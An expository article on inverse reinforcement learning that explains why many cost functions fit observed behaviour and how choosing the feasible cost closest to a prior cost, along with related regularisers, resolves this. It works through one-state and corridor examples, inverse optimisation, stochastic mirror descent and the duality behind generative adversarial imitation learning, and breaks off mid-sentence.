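# Regularised inverse reinforcement learning: how prior assumptions about costs select among the costs that fit observed behaviour

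## Inferring a cost from behaviour, and why many costs fit

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring the cost function that an agent is minimising from how it behaves. A cost function, or cost for short, assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the agent tries to keep those numbers low over time. IRL reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a cost and searches for good behaviour. The observed agent is called the expert, whether or not it performs well. Much of the literature uses rewards instead of costs. A reward is a cost with its sign reversed, so results about one carry over to the other.

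Researchers usually infer costs from behaviour because people can often do a task without being able to write down the trade-offs they are making. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of highway driving. A driver balances speed against following distance, distance from pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but doubted that they could assign weights to these factors. Economists encountered the same problem independently. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the example of a labour economist who wants to recover workers' preferences from their choices between job offers.

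Observed behaviour alone does not determine the cost. A cost of zero everywhere makes every course of action equally good, so it fits any behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) trace this observation to the 1998 paper in which Stuart Russell first proposed the problem, and add that the difficulty remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. A working method therefore needs a further rule for choosing among the costs that fit.

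### Costs, policies and occupancy measures

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution ν₀ over states, a transition law P(s′|s,a) giving the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a cost c(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

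Discounting makes a cost incurred t steps from now count γᵗ times as much as a cost incurred today. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, who work in costs rather than rewards, define the value of a state s under a policy as

V(s) = (1 − γ) · E[ c(s₀,a₀) + γ c(s₁,a₁) + γ² c(s₂,a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

The factor (1 − γ) turns the discounted sum into a weighted average, so a policy that incurs a cost of 3 at every step has value 3. An optimal policy minimises the average of V over the starting distribution.

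A policy's total cost can also be computed from its occupancy measure μ(s,a), the discounted share of time that the policy spends on each state-action pair. Suppose a robot starts in a corridor, where at each step it can wait or walk to its charging dock, and it stays at the dock once it arrives. With γ = 0.9, the policy of walking at once has occupancy 0.1 on walking and 0.9 on sitting at the dock. The policy of waiting forever has occupancy 1 on waiting. The total cost is the sum of μ(s,a)·c(s,a) over all pairs, which is linear in μ and linear in c. Most of the theory below depends on this linearity.

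### Two problems: recovering the cost and matching the expert

In the strict sense, IRL is the problem of finding a cost under which an expert's policy is optimal, given the rest of the decision process and either the policy itself or a sample of its behaviour. The goal of apprenticeship learning is only to find an apprentice policy that does about as well as the expert on the expert's true cost, whatever that cost may be.

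Abbeel and Ng showed that an algorithm can perform nearly as well as the expert without recovering the true cost. They assumed that the true cost is a weighted sum of known features, such as "has just hit another car". A policy's total cost is then the same weighted sum of its discounted feature totals, so if those totals lie within ε of the expert's, so does the total cost, for every permitted choice of weights. Their algorithm alternates between finding the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin and computing the best policy for those weights. It stops when no permitted weights give the expert a margin above ε. Abbeel and Ng state that the weights found along the way need not be the true ones.

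Someone who only wants to match the expert's performance in the expert's own environment can therefore sometimes do so without choosing among the costs that fit, but they have to choose one to interpret it as what the expert cares about or to use it in another environment.

### The feasible set as a linear programme

The feasible set is the set of all costs under which the expert's policy is optimal. Linear programming gives an exact description of it.

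An occupancy measure has to balance. For every state s′,

Σₐ μ(s′,a) = (1 − γ) ν₀(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′|s,a) μ(s,a).

The left side is the share of time spent in s′. The right side is the share due to starting there plus the share due to arriving from a previous state. Any non-negative μ that satisfies this equation is the occupancy measure of some policy, and dividing μ(s,a) by the total for state s gives that policy. An optimal policy can therefore be found by solving a linear programme that minimises Σ μ(s,a) c(s,a) over all such μ.

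Every linear programme has a partner, its dual. The dual of this one searches for a vector u, with one number per state, that makes Σ ν₀(s) u(s) as large as possible subject to a Bellman inequality for every state and action:

u(s) ≤ (1 − γ) c(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) u(s′).

The value assigned to s may not exceed what it would cost to take action a now and carry on at the assigned values. Let g(s,a) stand for the slack in the inequality, divided by (1 − γ):

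g(s,a) = c(s,a) − [ u(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) u(s′) ] / (1 − γ).

The slack is never negative. Multiplying it by μ(s,a), summing over all pairs and applying the balance condition gives

Σ μ(s,a) c(s,a) − Σ ν₀(s) u(s) = Σ μ(s,a) g(s,a) ≥ 0.

So no policy can have a cost lower than Σ ν₀(s) u(s). If g is zero on every state-action pair the expert visits, the expert's cost equals this bound and the expert is optimal. Conversely, by duality, if the expert is optimal, then some u makes g zero on all those pairs. The condition that the slack g is zero wherever the expert's occupancy is positive is called complementary slackness, and Junca and Leiva use it to define the feasible set. A cost c is feasible if some vector u satisfies all the Bellman inequalities, with equality at every state-action pair the expert visits.

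Writing Φ(s) for u(s)/(1 − γ) and rearranging the definition of g gives a recipe for producing feasible costs:

c(s,a) = g(s,a) + Φ(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) Φ(s′).

Any function Φ of the state, combined with any non-negative gaps g that are zero where the expert goes, gives a feasible cost, and every feasible cost arises in this way. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi prove the corresponding result for tasks of fixed length in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

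The recipe also shows how little the data determine the cost. Suppose an expert visits every state and takes the same action each time it visits a given state. Φ contributes one free number per state, and the gaps contribute one for each action not taken in each state, so there are as many free numbers as entries in the cost table. The expert's behaviour therefore imposes only inequalities on the entries, without fixing any entry or any exact relation between them.

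*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes the same set geometrically. The occupancy measures form a polytope, a many-sided solid with flat faces, and the expert's occupancy measure is one point in it. A cost is feasible if no other point in the polytope has a lower total cost. The feasible costs form a cone, meaning that adding two of them, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another feasible cost. The cone is wide when the expert is at a sharp corner of the polytope. An expert that mixes between actions is on an edge or a face, where the cone is thinner because the actions it mixes must be equally good.

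The analysis so far assumes that the expert is exactly optimal. Other assumptions about how costs relate to behaviour give different sets of costs that fit. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) lists several, including an expert that is more likely to choose better actions but does not always do so, and an expert whose shortfall from the optimum stays below a known threshold. Allowing this shortfall enlarges the set, because a cost then only needs to make the expert nearly optimal.

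### One state, three actions

A simple example of the problem has one state, three actions and an expert that always takes action 1. Every action returns the agent to the same state, so the Bellman inequality for action a is u ≤ (1 − γ)cₐ + γu, which simplifies to u ≤ cₐ whatever the discount factor γ. Equality must hold for action 1, so u = c₁. The feasible set therefore consists of all costs (c₁, c₂, c₃) with c₁ ≤ c₂ and c₁ ≤ c₃.

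Three members of this set look quite unlike one another:

| Cost (c₁, c₂, c₃) | u | Gaps (g₁, g₂, g₃) | Optimal behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | anything |
| (0, 1, 1) | 0 | (0, 1, 1) | action 1 only |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.5) | 0.4 | (0, 0, 0.1) | any mix of actions 1 and 2 |

All three costs satisfy the inequalities, and the expert's policy is optimal under each. Under (0, 0, 0), the agent has no reason to prefer any action. Under (0, 1, 1), actions 2 and 3 are equally bad. Under (0.4, 0.4, 0.5), action 2 is as good as action 1, and the expert happens never to use it.

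The observations rule out some costs, such as (0.5, 0.4, 0.6), under which action 2 would have a lower cost than action 1. If each of the three numbers can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the possible costs form a cube, and requiring c₁ to be the smallest leaves a third of it.

### Where the ambiguity comes from

Constant costs are the simplest source of ambiguity. Under (5, 5, 5), every policy costs 5, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. Adding a constant to an informative cost also leaves the optimal policies unchanged, as with (0, 1, 1) and (5, 6, 6). This assumes that the process runs forever. If a task can end early, an extra cost of 1 per step favours finishing sooner, so it can change which policy is optimal.

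The unit of measurement is a second reason many costs fit. Multiplying (0, 1, 1) by ten gives (0, 10, 10), and the expert behaves the same under both. Kim and colleagues remove this freedom by requiring rewards to be non-negative and to sum to one. However, the constant reward still meets these conditions, and they warn that a solver may return it, depending on how it breaks ties.

Potential shaping is harder to spot. It adds Φ(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) Φ(s′) to the cost, for any function Φ of the state. Along any path, each step's −γΦ(s′) cancels against the next step's Φ(s′), leaving only (1 − γ) times the potential of the starting state, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount. In the corridor example, if each step in the corridor costs 1, whether the robot waits or walks, and the dock costs nothing, shaping with Φ = −1 in the corridor and Φ = 0 at the dock gives a new cost in which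 waiting costs 0.9 and both walking and the dock cost nothing. The original cost penalises being in the corridor and the new one penalises only waiting, but walking at once beats waiting for ever by 0.9 under both.

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced this transformation in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) and proved that, apart from rescaling, it is the only change that preserves optimal policies under every transition law. Within one known environment, many more changes preserve them, because the gaps g can also vary. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues characterised these changes exactly for an expert that uses every optimal action with positive probability. The behaviour of such an expert shows which actions are optimal in each state, but not how much worse the others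 are. In the one-state example, this stronger assumption rules out (0, 0, 0) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.5), because under either cost the expert would also have used other actions. It leaves (0, 1, 1), (0, 0.01, 7) and every other cost in which c₁ is strictly smallest.

The last source is the part of the environment that the expert never enters. Complementary slackness requires equality only where the occupancy measure is positive, so the costs in unvisited states need only satisfy the inequalities. Suppose the robot's corridor has a second door, leading to a storeroom where the robot can stand by the left wall or the right wall forever. The expert always walks to the dock, and walking and the dock both have zero cost. The expert remains optimal if standing by the left wall costs 2 and standing by the right wall costs 30, or the reverse. Skalse and colleagues point out one limit on this freedom, which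 is that the cost of entering the unvisited region has to compensate for the costs inside it. If standing by the left wall costs −1 per step, then going through the storeroom door must cost at least 9, or the expert would have gone there.

Junca and Leiva avoid the issue by assuming that every state has a positive chance of being the starting state, so that the expert's occupancy reaches all of them. When this assumption fails, the exact definition of the feasible set matters. Some earlier work required the expert's action to be optimal in every state, visited or not. In *Offline Inverse RL* (2024), Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli examined what this requirement implies for a fixed batch of data. In a state where the expert's action is unknown, a cost is certain to qualify only if it makes all actions optimal. If the data miss at least one state at every stage of the task, only costs of a trivial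 form are certain to qualify. Their later definition requires only that the expert's total cost from the start be minimal, as does the linear programme above.

### What more demonstrations change

More data does not remove this ambiguity. In the one-state example, every demonstration shows action 1, so the feasible set is the same after a million demonstrations as after one. Lazzati and colleagues make the general point that infinitely many rewards fit the expert's behaviour however many demonstrations there are. A different assumption about the expert does not necessarily help either, since Kang proves that shaping still has no effect on the behaviour of experts that also seek randomness in their actions.

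Too few demonstrations cause a separate error, which is that the learner gets the expert's policy wrong. Suppose the expert actually takes action 2 one time in a hundred. Twenty demonstrations have an 82% chance of showing nothing but action 1, and a learner that trusts them will accept (0, 1, 1), although an optimal expert that sometimes takes action 2 must have c₁ = c₂. More observation cures this. For apprenticeship learning with k features, Abbeel and Ng proved that

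m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

demonstrations are enough to come within ε of the expert's performance with probability at least 1 − δ. Halving the permitted shortfall ε quadruples the number, and no further demonstrations of the same kind would say which of the fitting weights are the true ones.

Lazzati and colleagues report that, with free access to samples of the transitions and of the expert's actions, known algorithms can estimate the whole feasible set using a number of samples that grows at most with the square of the number of states. They also prove that, without further assumptions, the set cannot be learned efficiently when the state space is very large or continuous, even if rewards and transitions are linear in known features.

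Adding demonstrators who know different things can shrink the feasible set itself. Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 teleporting shortcuts, recording 100 trajectories from each of 20 demonstrators who knew about only one shortcut each. Their method keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator is nearly optimal, then picks one that separates the demonstrators from a baseline policy. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the recovered reward. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with all twenty, while a standard method that fits a single reward to the pooled data went from 0.564 to 0.550. The improvement depended on each added demonstrator knowing something the others did not, and on a stated limit to how bad each demonstrator could be, but many applications have one expert and no such limit.

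### Ill-posed problems and regularisation

A problem is ill-posed when its data do not fix a unique, stable answer. IRL is ill-posed because its answer is not unique, for the reasons just given, and not stable, since an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can change the feasible set abruptly. For example, if an expert never takes action 2, any costs with c₁ ≤ c₂ fit, but if it takes action 2 once in a million steps, only costs with c₁ = c₂ fit.

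The standard remedy, regularisation, is much older than IRL. It adds a rule for choosing among solutions that fit equally well. For example, the equation x + y = 2 has a line of solutions, including (2, 0), (0, 2) and (5, −3). A common rule is to choose the solution with the smallest norm, which minimises x² + y² and gives (1, 1). Someone who had reason to expect an answer near (3, 0) could instead choose the solution closest to that point, which is (2.5, −0.5).

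Regularisation also buys stability. The two equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.001y = 2 have exactly one solution, (2, 0). Change the last number to 2.001 and the solution jumps to (1, 1). An error of 0.001 in the data has moved the answer by 1 in each coordinate. The usual fix is to stop insisting on an exact fit and minimise

(misfit to the data) + α · (x² + y²),

where the misfit is the sum of squared errors in the two equations and α, the regularisation weight, sets how much the second term counts. At α = 0.01 both versions of the data give an answer within 0.01 of (1, 1). The price is bias. If the truth was (2, 0), the regularised answer is stable and wrong, and nothing in the fit will reveal it, because (1, 1) misses the second equation by only 0.001.

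IRL uses the same scheme. The misfit term measures how far the expert is from optimal under a candidate cost. Alternatively, the method can require an exact fit and search only within the feasible set. The second term becomes a cost regulariser, a function that scores how plausible each cost function is before we look at the behaviour.

In IRL, the smallest-norm rule always selects the zero cost, which carries no information about the expert, even though the same rule gives a reasonable default for x + y = 2. For example, the smallest-norm cost satisfying c₁ ≤ c₂ and c₁ ≤ c₃ is (0, 0, 0). The same holds in every decision process, because the zero cost is always feasible. Ng and Russell saw this degeneracy as a key issue in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which gave the field its first algorithms, and chose costs that separate the expert's policy from its alternatives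 as sharply as possible. Another option is to choose the feasible cost closest to a nonzero reference cost.

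## Choosing the feasible cost closest to a prior cost

People who observe an expert often already have a rough idea of the expert's cost. An analyst watching a shop manager reorder stock, for example, can look up wholesale and retail prices. Observers can express such knowledge as a single guessed cost function, the prior cost ĉ, and choose the feasible cost closest to it.

The rule comes from inverse optimisation, a branch of operations research that looks for an objective that would make an observed decision optimal. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, also include methods that infer constraints and methods that make the decision only approximately optimal. Usually, many objectives fit the decision, so the method chooses the one with the lowest value of a criterion F. IRL is the case in which the decision is a policy and the objective is a cost function, so F is a cost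 regulariser.

### Inverse optimisation before IRL

*Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization* (2025) dates the field of inverse optimization to Ahuja and Orlin's *Inverse Optimization* (2001). Ahuja and Orlin trace the idea to geophysics, and mathematical programmers' interest in it to papers by Burton and Toint from 1992 and 1994. In the geophysical problem, geologists divide a region into square cells and roughly estimate how long seismic waves take to pass between neighbouring cells. After an earthquake, monitoring stations record when the waves arrive. If the waves take the quickest path, the geologists can use the arrival times to correct their estimates.

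Ahuja and Orlin treated the general case of a linear programme. They start with a cost vector and an observed solution, and look for the smallest change to the costs under which the solution is optimal. Complementary slackness describes the costs that qualify, just as it describes the feasible set in a Markov decision process. They measure a change either by the weighted sum of the absolute changes to the entries or by the largest weighted change to any entry. With either measure, the inverse problem is also a linear programme.

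For shortest paths, the method lowers costs only on stretches of road that belong to the observed path and not to the estimated best one, by just enough to make the two paths' total costs equal. Suppose three roads join two towns, with estimated travel times of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5 hours, and a driver who knows the area takes the first, although the second is quickest under the estimates. The method lowers the first road's time by 0.4, giving (0.2, 0.2, 0.5), so the first and second roads are now both shortest paths.

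Ahuja and Orlin also discuss road tolls. A planner who wants drivers to use a particular set of routes can change the cost of each road by charging a toll, and the smallest total change is then the smallest total toll. In IRL, a cost's distance from ĉ measures how implausible that cost is rather than an amount someone pays, and the choice of distance measure is an assumption.

Erkin, Bailey and colleagues (2010) applied inverse optimisation to Markov decision processes in *Eliciting Patients' Revealed Preferences*. They wanted to learn how patients value different states of health without asking them abstract questions, and used the timing of living-donor liver transplants as their example. They started with the expected number of days of life, unadjusted for quality of life, and altered these numbers until the patient's observed choice became optimal. One patient accepted a transplant earlier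 than life expectancy alone would justify. The method lowered the value of life before the transplant and left the value of life after it unchanged, although a higher value after the transplant could also explain the choice. Erkin and colleagues suggest that the patient may have had a poor quality of life before the transplant or may have preferred to settle the matter sooner.

### Projecting the prior cost

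Junca and Leiva use squared distance. Write μ_E for the expert's occupancy measure and g for the slack in the Bellman inequalities. Their first problem is to

minimise Σ (c(s,a) − ĉ(s,a))² over allowed costs c and vectors u,

subject to g(s,a) ≥ 0 for every state and action, and Σ μ_E(s,a) g(s,a) = 0.

The two constraints require c to be feasible. The solution is the projection of ĉ onto the feasible set, meaning the point in the set closest to ĉ in straight-line distance. This point is unique because the feasible set is convex. If ĉ is already feasible, the projection is ĉ itself, and the demonstrations don't change it. For this reason, Junca and Leiva require ĉ to come from outside the demonstrations, for example from market prices or physical constraints.

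In the example with one state, three actions and an expert that always takes action 1, suppose ĉ = (0.6, 0.2, 0.5). Action 2 is best under ĉ, so ĉ is not feasible. The feasible costs have c₁ ≤ c₂ and c₁ ≤ c₃. The smallest squared change that satisfies the first inequality moves c₁ and c₂ to their average, 0.4. The second inequality then holds, so c₃ can stay at 0.5. The projection is (0.4, 0.4, 0.5), at a squared distance of 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 from ĉ.

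Action 1 now only ties with action 2. A tie occurs whenever ĉ is infeasible, because the closest point of a convex set to a point outside it is always on the boundary. Junca and Leiva prove that the expert's policy is optimal under the projected cost, but other policies can be optimal as well. A planner given (0.4, 0.4, 0.5) may choose action 2 every time. With a worse prior, such as ĉ = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the projection is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and every policy is optimal. Making the expert's action the only optimal one requires an additional rule, such as a minimum gap between it and the other actions.

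In problems with several states, the size of each correction depends on how much time the competing policies spend on each state-action pair. Suppose the robot in the corridor walks to its dock at once, with γ = 0.9, while ĉ assigns 0.44 to waiting, 1 to walking and 0.58 to sitting at the dock. Under ĉ, waiting for ever costs 0.44 and walking at once costs 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.58 = 0.622, so waiting has the lower cost. The projection changes the three costs to 0.54, 0.99 and 0.49, and both policies then cost 0.54. The robot spends a tenth of its discounted time walking and nine tenths at the dock, so the cost of sitting at the dock changes nine times as much as the cost of walking.

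Some errors in ĉ carry over unchanged to the projection. Adding a constant or a potential-shaping term to ĉ adds the same term to the projection, as long as the allowed set permits it. For example, (5.6, 5.2, 5.5) projects to (5.4, 5.4, 5.5). Feasibility does not depend on such terms, so the demonstrations cannot correct them.

The same description of the feasible set holds when there are infinitely many states and actions. Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues derive it from duality and complementary slackness in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024), but they exclude trivial costs with a normalisation constraint instead of a prior cost.

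### Other ways to measure distance

The closest feasible cost depends on the measure of distance. For ĉ = (0.6, 0.2, 0.5) and an expert that always takes action 1, the three common measures give:

| Distance from ĉ | Closest feasible costs | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared changes | (0.4, 0.4, 0.5) | 0.08 |
| Sum of absolute changes | (t, t, 0.5) for any t from 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.4 |
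| Largest single change | (0.4, 0.4, t) for any t from 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.2 |

Under absolute distance, c₁ can fall by the full 0.4, or it can fall by less while c₂ rises to make up the difference. c₂ can rise by at most 0.3, because beyond that action 3 would be cheaper than action 1. All of these solutions are equally close to ĉ, including the uninformative (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Unlike squared distance, absolute distance therefore needs a tie-breaking rule. The shortest-path method of Ahuja and Orlin picks the solution that changes only c₁, the observed action's cost.

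Absolute distance still suits a prior that is probably right in most entries and badly wrong in a few, because it can confine the correction to a few entries. Squared distance penalises large changes heavily and so spreads the correction out, which suits a prior with small errors everywhere.

Either measure can also give more weight to the entries that someone trusts more. If the squared change to c₂ counts three times as much as the others, the answer in the example becomes (0.3, 0.3, 0.5), which is closer to the prior's 0.2 for action 2. Junca and Leiva weight all entries equally.

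### When the expert is not optimal

The projection problem has a solution only if the expert is exactly optimal under some allowed cost. Suppose the allowed costs are the weighted averages of (0, 1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 1). Action 1 is strictly best under all of them, so an expert that takes action 2 one time in ten is suboptimal under every allowed cost, and the problem has no solution.

Junca and Leiva describe the problem as infeasible whenever the expert is suboptimal. This is true in the example above, but a solution always exists when constant costs are allowed. Their own algorithm allows them, since each entry can take any value from −1 to 1. The solution can be useless, however. If the expert takes all three actions, even if it takes actions 2 and 3 only once each in a thousand decisions, only constant costs are feasible, and (0.6, 0.2, 0.5) projects to about (0.43, 0.43, 0.43).

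Junca and Leiva therefore drop the requirement that the expert be optimal and charge for violations of it instead. Their relaxed problem is to

minimise α · Σ (c(s,a) − ĉ(s,a))² + Σ μ_E(s,a) g(s,a), subject to g(s,a) ≥ 0.

For a given c, the best choice of u makes the second sum equal to the expert's excess cost, which is its total cost minus the lowest total cost of any policy. The weight α sets the trade-off between this excess cost and the squared distance from c to ĉ.

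The expert in the earlier example takes action 2 one time in ten. If ĉ = (0, 1, 0.5) and α = 0.1, the solution to the relaxed problem is (0, 0.75, 0.75), halfway between the two basis costs. The expert's excess cost under this solution is 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075, compared with 0.1 under ĉ. For any α of 0.05 or less, the solution is (0, 0.5, 1), which gives action 2, the expert's mistake, the lowest cost the allowed set permits.

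If the expert is optimal under some allowed cost, the relaxed problem can still give the exact projection. In the original example, with an expert that always takes action 1 and ĉ = (0.6, 0.2, 0.5), every positive α up to 2.5 gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.5). As α rises above 2.5, the solution moves back towards ĉ. At α = 5 it is (0.5, 0.3, 0.5), and the expert's action costs 0.2 more than the best action.

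The relaxation also makes the recovered cost less sensitive to small changes in the expert's behaviour. Suppose ĉ = (0.2, 0.6, 0.5), which is feasible for an expert that always takes action 1. If the expert instead takes action 2 once in a million steps, the exact projection changes to (0.4, 0.4, 0.5), where the first two actions tie. The relaxed solution with α = 0.1 differs from ĉ by only 0.000005 in each of the first two entries.

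### What Proposition 3 guarantees

Junca and Leiva characterise the solution of the relaxed problem in their Proposition 3. They state that a pair (c_A, u_A) is a solution if and only if the apprentice policy is optimal under c_A and u_A is the optimal value function for c_A. They also show that the minimum of the objective is

α · Σ (c_A(s,a) − ĉ(s,a))² + (expert's total cost under c_A) − (apprentice's total cost under c_A).

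The proof defines the apprentice policy through the multipliers on the Bellman inequalities. Each multiplier measures how much the minimum would improve if its inequality were slightly looser. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero shows that the multipliers satisfy the balance condition for occupancy measures, so they describe a policy. By complementary slackness, this policy uses only actions whose inequalities hold with equality, so it is optimal under c_A.

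Only the "only if" half of the proposition is informative, because any cost meets the second condition when paired with its own optimal policy and value function. In the three-action example, the cost (1, 0, 0) meets it with the policy of taking action 2, even though this cost makes the expert's action the worst one and is far from ĉ. The "only if" half shows that the learned policy and the learned cost are consistent, in that the apprentice does at least as well as the expert under c_A. It does not establish how the two compare under the true cost.

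If ĉ is an allowed cost, the objective also limits how far the solution can be from ĉ. Choosing c = ĉ makes the distance term zero and leaves only the expert's excess cost under ĉ. The solution's objective value cannot be higher than this, so its squared distance from ĉ is at most that excess cost divided by α. In the original example, the excess cost under ĉ is 0.4, so with α = 1 the squared distance is at most 0.4, and its actual value is 0.08.

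### The min-max form

Solving the relaxed problem directly requires the transition law P and has one inequality for every state-action pair. Junca and Leiva instead put the inequalities into the objective, with multipliers μ(s,a):

min over c and u, max over μ, of α · Σ (c − ĉ)² + Σ (μ_E − μ) g.

If the slack at a pair is negative, the maximisation can raise the objective by putting weight on that pair, so the minimisation has to avoid negative slacks. At the solution, μ is the apprentice's occupancy measure. Rescaling can bring any cost into the range from −1 to 1, so Junca and Leiva search for c and u within that range. They search for μ among non-negative vectors that sum to one.

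The objective is convex in c and u and linear in μ, so gradient steps can approach a solution by moving c and u downhill and μ uphill. The gradient with respect to c is

2α(c − ĉ) + μ_E − μ.

A downhill step therefore lowers the cost of pairs where the expert's occupancy exceeds μ, raises it where the expert's occupancy is below μ, and pulls every entry towards ĉ. The gradient with respect to u measures how far μ is from satisfying the balance condition. The uphill direction for μ is −g, which shifts weight towards the pairs with the lowest slack.

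In the three-action example with α = 1 and ĉ = (0.6, 0.2, 0.5), c starts at ĉ and μ starts at one third for each action. One step of size 0.1 changes c to about (0.53, 0.23, 0.53). It also raises μ for action 2 to 0.341, because that action had the lowest cost. As later steps reduce μ for action 3, the pull towards ĉ brings that action's cost back down to 0.5.

### Stochastic mirror descent

Junca and Leiva assume that the learner can sample the next state after any action in any state and can draw state-action pairs from the expert's occupancy measure, but not that it knows P or μ_E. One way to draw a pair is to follow the expert, stop at each step with probability 1 − γ, and record the state and action at which the run stops.

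Their algorithm uses stochastic mirror descent. It is stochastic because it estimates each gradient from a few samples. Mirror descent generalises gradient descent by letting the measure of step length suit the set being searched. For c and u, the algorithm uses ordinary distance. For μ, it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference between probability distributions, which turns each step into a multiplication and so keeps μ positive. Each iteration has four steps:

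1. Draw one pair from the current μ and one from the expert, and sample a next state for each. Draw a third pair uniformly from all state-action pairs.
2. Lower the cost of the expert's pair, raise the cost of the pair from μ, and move the cost of the third pair towards ĉ. The last move includes a factor equal to the number of state-action pairs, to compensate for sampling only one of them.
3. Adjust u at the sampled states and their successors, then clip c and u to the range from −1 to 1.
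4. Draw another pair uniformly, sample its next state and estimate its slack. Multiply μ for that pair by a factor that is above one if the estimated slack is negative and below one if it is positive, then rescale μ to sum to one.

The output is the average of c, u and μ over all iterations, and the apprentice policy follows from the averaged μ.

Junca and Leiva measure accuracy by the duality gap, which is the total amount by which the objective could still change if each side chose its best reply to the other. For an expected gap of at most ε, they state that the number of iterations T must be at least the larger of two quantities, of order

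α²|S|³|A|² / ε² and |S||A| log(|S||A|) / ε²,

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Halving ε quadruples both. Doubling α quadruples the first, and doubling the number of states multiplies it by eight. At α = 0 the first quantity vanishes, and the stated requirement grows only slightly faster than the number of state-action pairs. A prior cost therefore narrows the choice of answers but adds to the computation needed to guarantee a given gap.

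A small gap means that the learned cost is nearly optimal for the relaxed objective. Junca and Leiva prove in Proposition 4 that the objective exceeds its minimum by at most ε on average. This does not directly bound the performance of the policy computed from the averaged μ, because the bound uses the apprentice policy from the exact solution and the averaged μ may not satisfy the balance condition.

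### Convex hulls of basis costs

Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2021), in *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, had already reached a similar min-max problem without a prior cost. They assume that the true cost lies in the convex hull of known basis costs b₁, …, bₙ, which means it is a weighted average of them with non-negative weights that sum to one. In a stock-control problem, the basis costs might represent ordering, storage and lost sales.

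Their apprentice policy minimises the largest amount by which its total cost exceeds the expert's under any cost in the hull. For a given policy, this difference is linear in the weights, so it is largest at one of the basis costs bᵢ. A linear programme can therefore find the policy by minimising ε, subject to the apprentice's total cost exceeding the expert's by at most ε under each bᵢ. The dual programme minimises Σ μ_E g over the weights and vectors u, subject to g ≥ 0. This is the relaxed problem of Junca and Leiva with α = 0 and the hull as the set of allowed costs.

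Kamoutsi and colleagues prove that, if the expert is optimal under the true cost, the solutions of the dual are exactly the costs in the hull that make the expert optimal. Junca and Leiva extend this result to any convex set of allowed costs. With α = 0, all feasible costs are equally good solutions. For example, the hull of (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0) contains every cost of the form (1 − w, w, w) with w between 0 and 1. If the expert always takes action 1, every w of at least 0.5 gives a solution, including the uninformative (0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

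The hull provides a guarantee about the true cost that Proposition 3 does not. If the true cost is in the hull, the apprentice's total cost is lower than the expert's by at least the smallest excess cost the expert has under any cost in the hull. For the expert that takes action 2 one time in ten, and the hull of (0, 1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 1), this smallest excess cost is 0.05. The apprentice always takes action 1, so its total cost is at least 0.05 lower than the expert's whichever cost in the hull is the true one. The guarantee fails if the basis costs leave out something the expert cares about.

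Kamoutsi and colleagues also use features to represent μ and u, so their algorithm does not need to store a number for every state. The number of samples it needs grows in proportion to the number of features, regardless of the number of states and actions. However, the bound on the apprentice's performance includes an error term for whatever the features cannot represent.

Junca and Leiva's approach does not require choosing basis costs, and lets each entry of the cost range from −1 to 1. The set of these costs is also a convex hull, but it has 2^(|S||A|) corners, which is more than a million for 20 state-action pairs. Junca and Leiva suggest setting α = 0 when no prior cost is available. With α = 0, the zero cost is always among the solutions, because the set includes it and every expert has zero excess cost under it. The exact apprentice policy then copies the expert, including any mistakes,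 and the cost that the algorithm returns depends on its starting point and random samples.

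## How the cost regulariser changes the learned policy

People who recover a cost usually plan with it, so the regulariser used to choose among costs also affects the policy. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) shows that penalising implausible costs amounts to penalising the apprentice for differing from the expert in how often it visits each state and takes each action there. The regulariser determines how that difference is measured.

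### The duality theorem

Ho and Ermon study a procedure with two steps. The first step, IRL, finds the cost c that maximises

−ψ(c) + min over π of [ Σ μ(s,a) c(s,a) − H(π) ] − Σ μ_E(s,a) c(s,a).

Here ψ is a convex cost regulariser, μ is the occupancy measure of the policy π, and H(π) is the policy's entropy, which measures how random its actions are. The formula favours plausible costs under which the expert does well and other policies do badly. The second step, planning, finds the policy that minimises Σ μc − H(π) for the recovered cost. According to the theorem, the two steps together produce the policy that minimises

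ψ*(μ − μ_E) − H(π),

where ψ* is the convex conjugate of ψ. Written out, ψ*(μ − μ_E) is the largest value of Σ (μ − μ_E)c − ψ(c) over all costs c. The sum is the apprentice's excess cost over the expert, so ψ* is the worst excess cost under any cost function, after subtracting that function's implausibility.

The proof treats the problem as a game over the function

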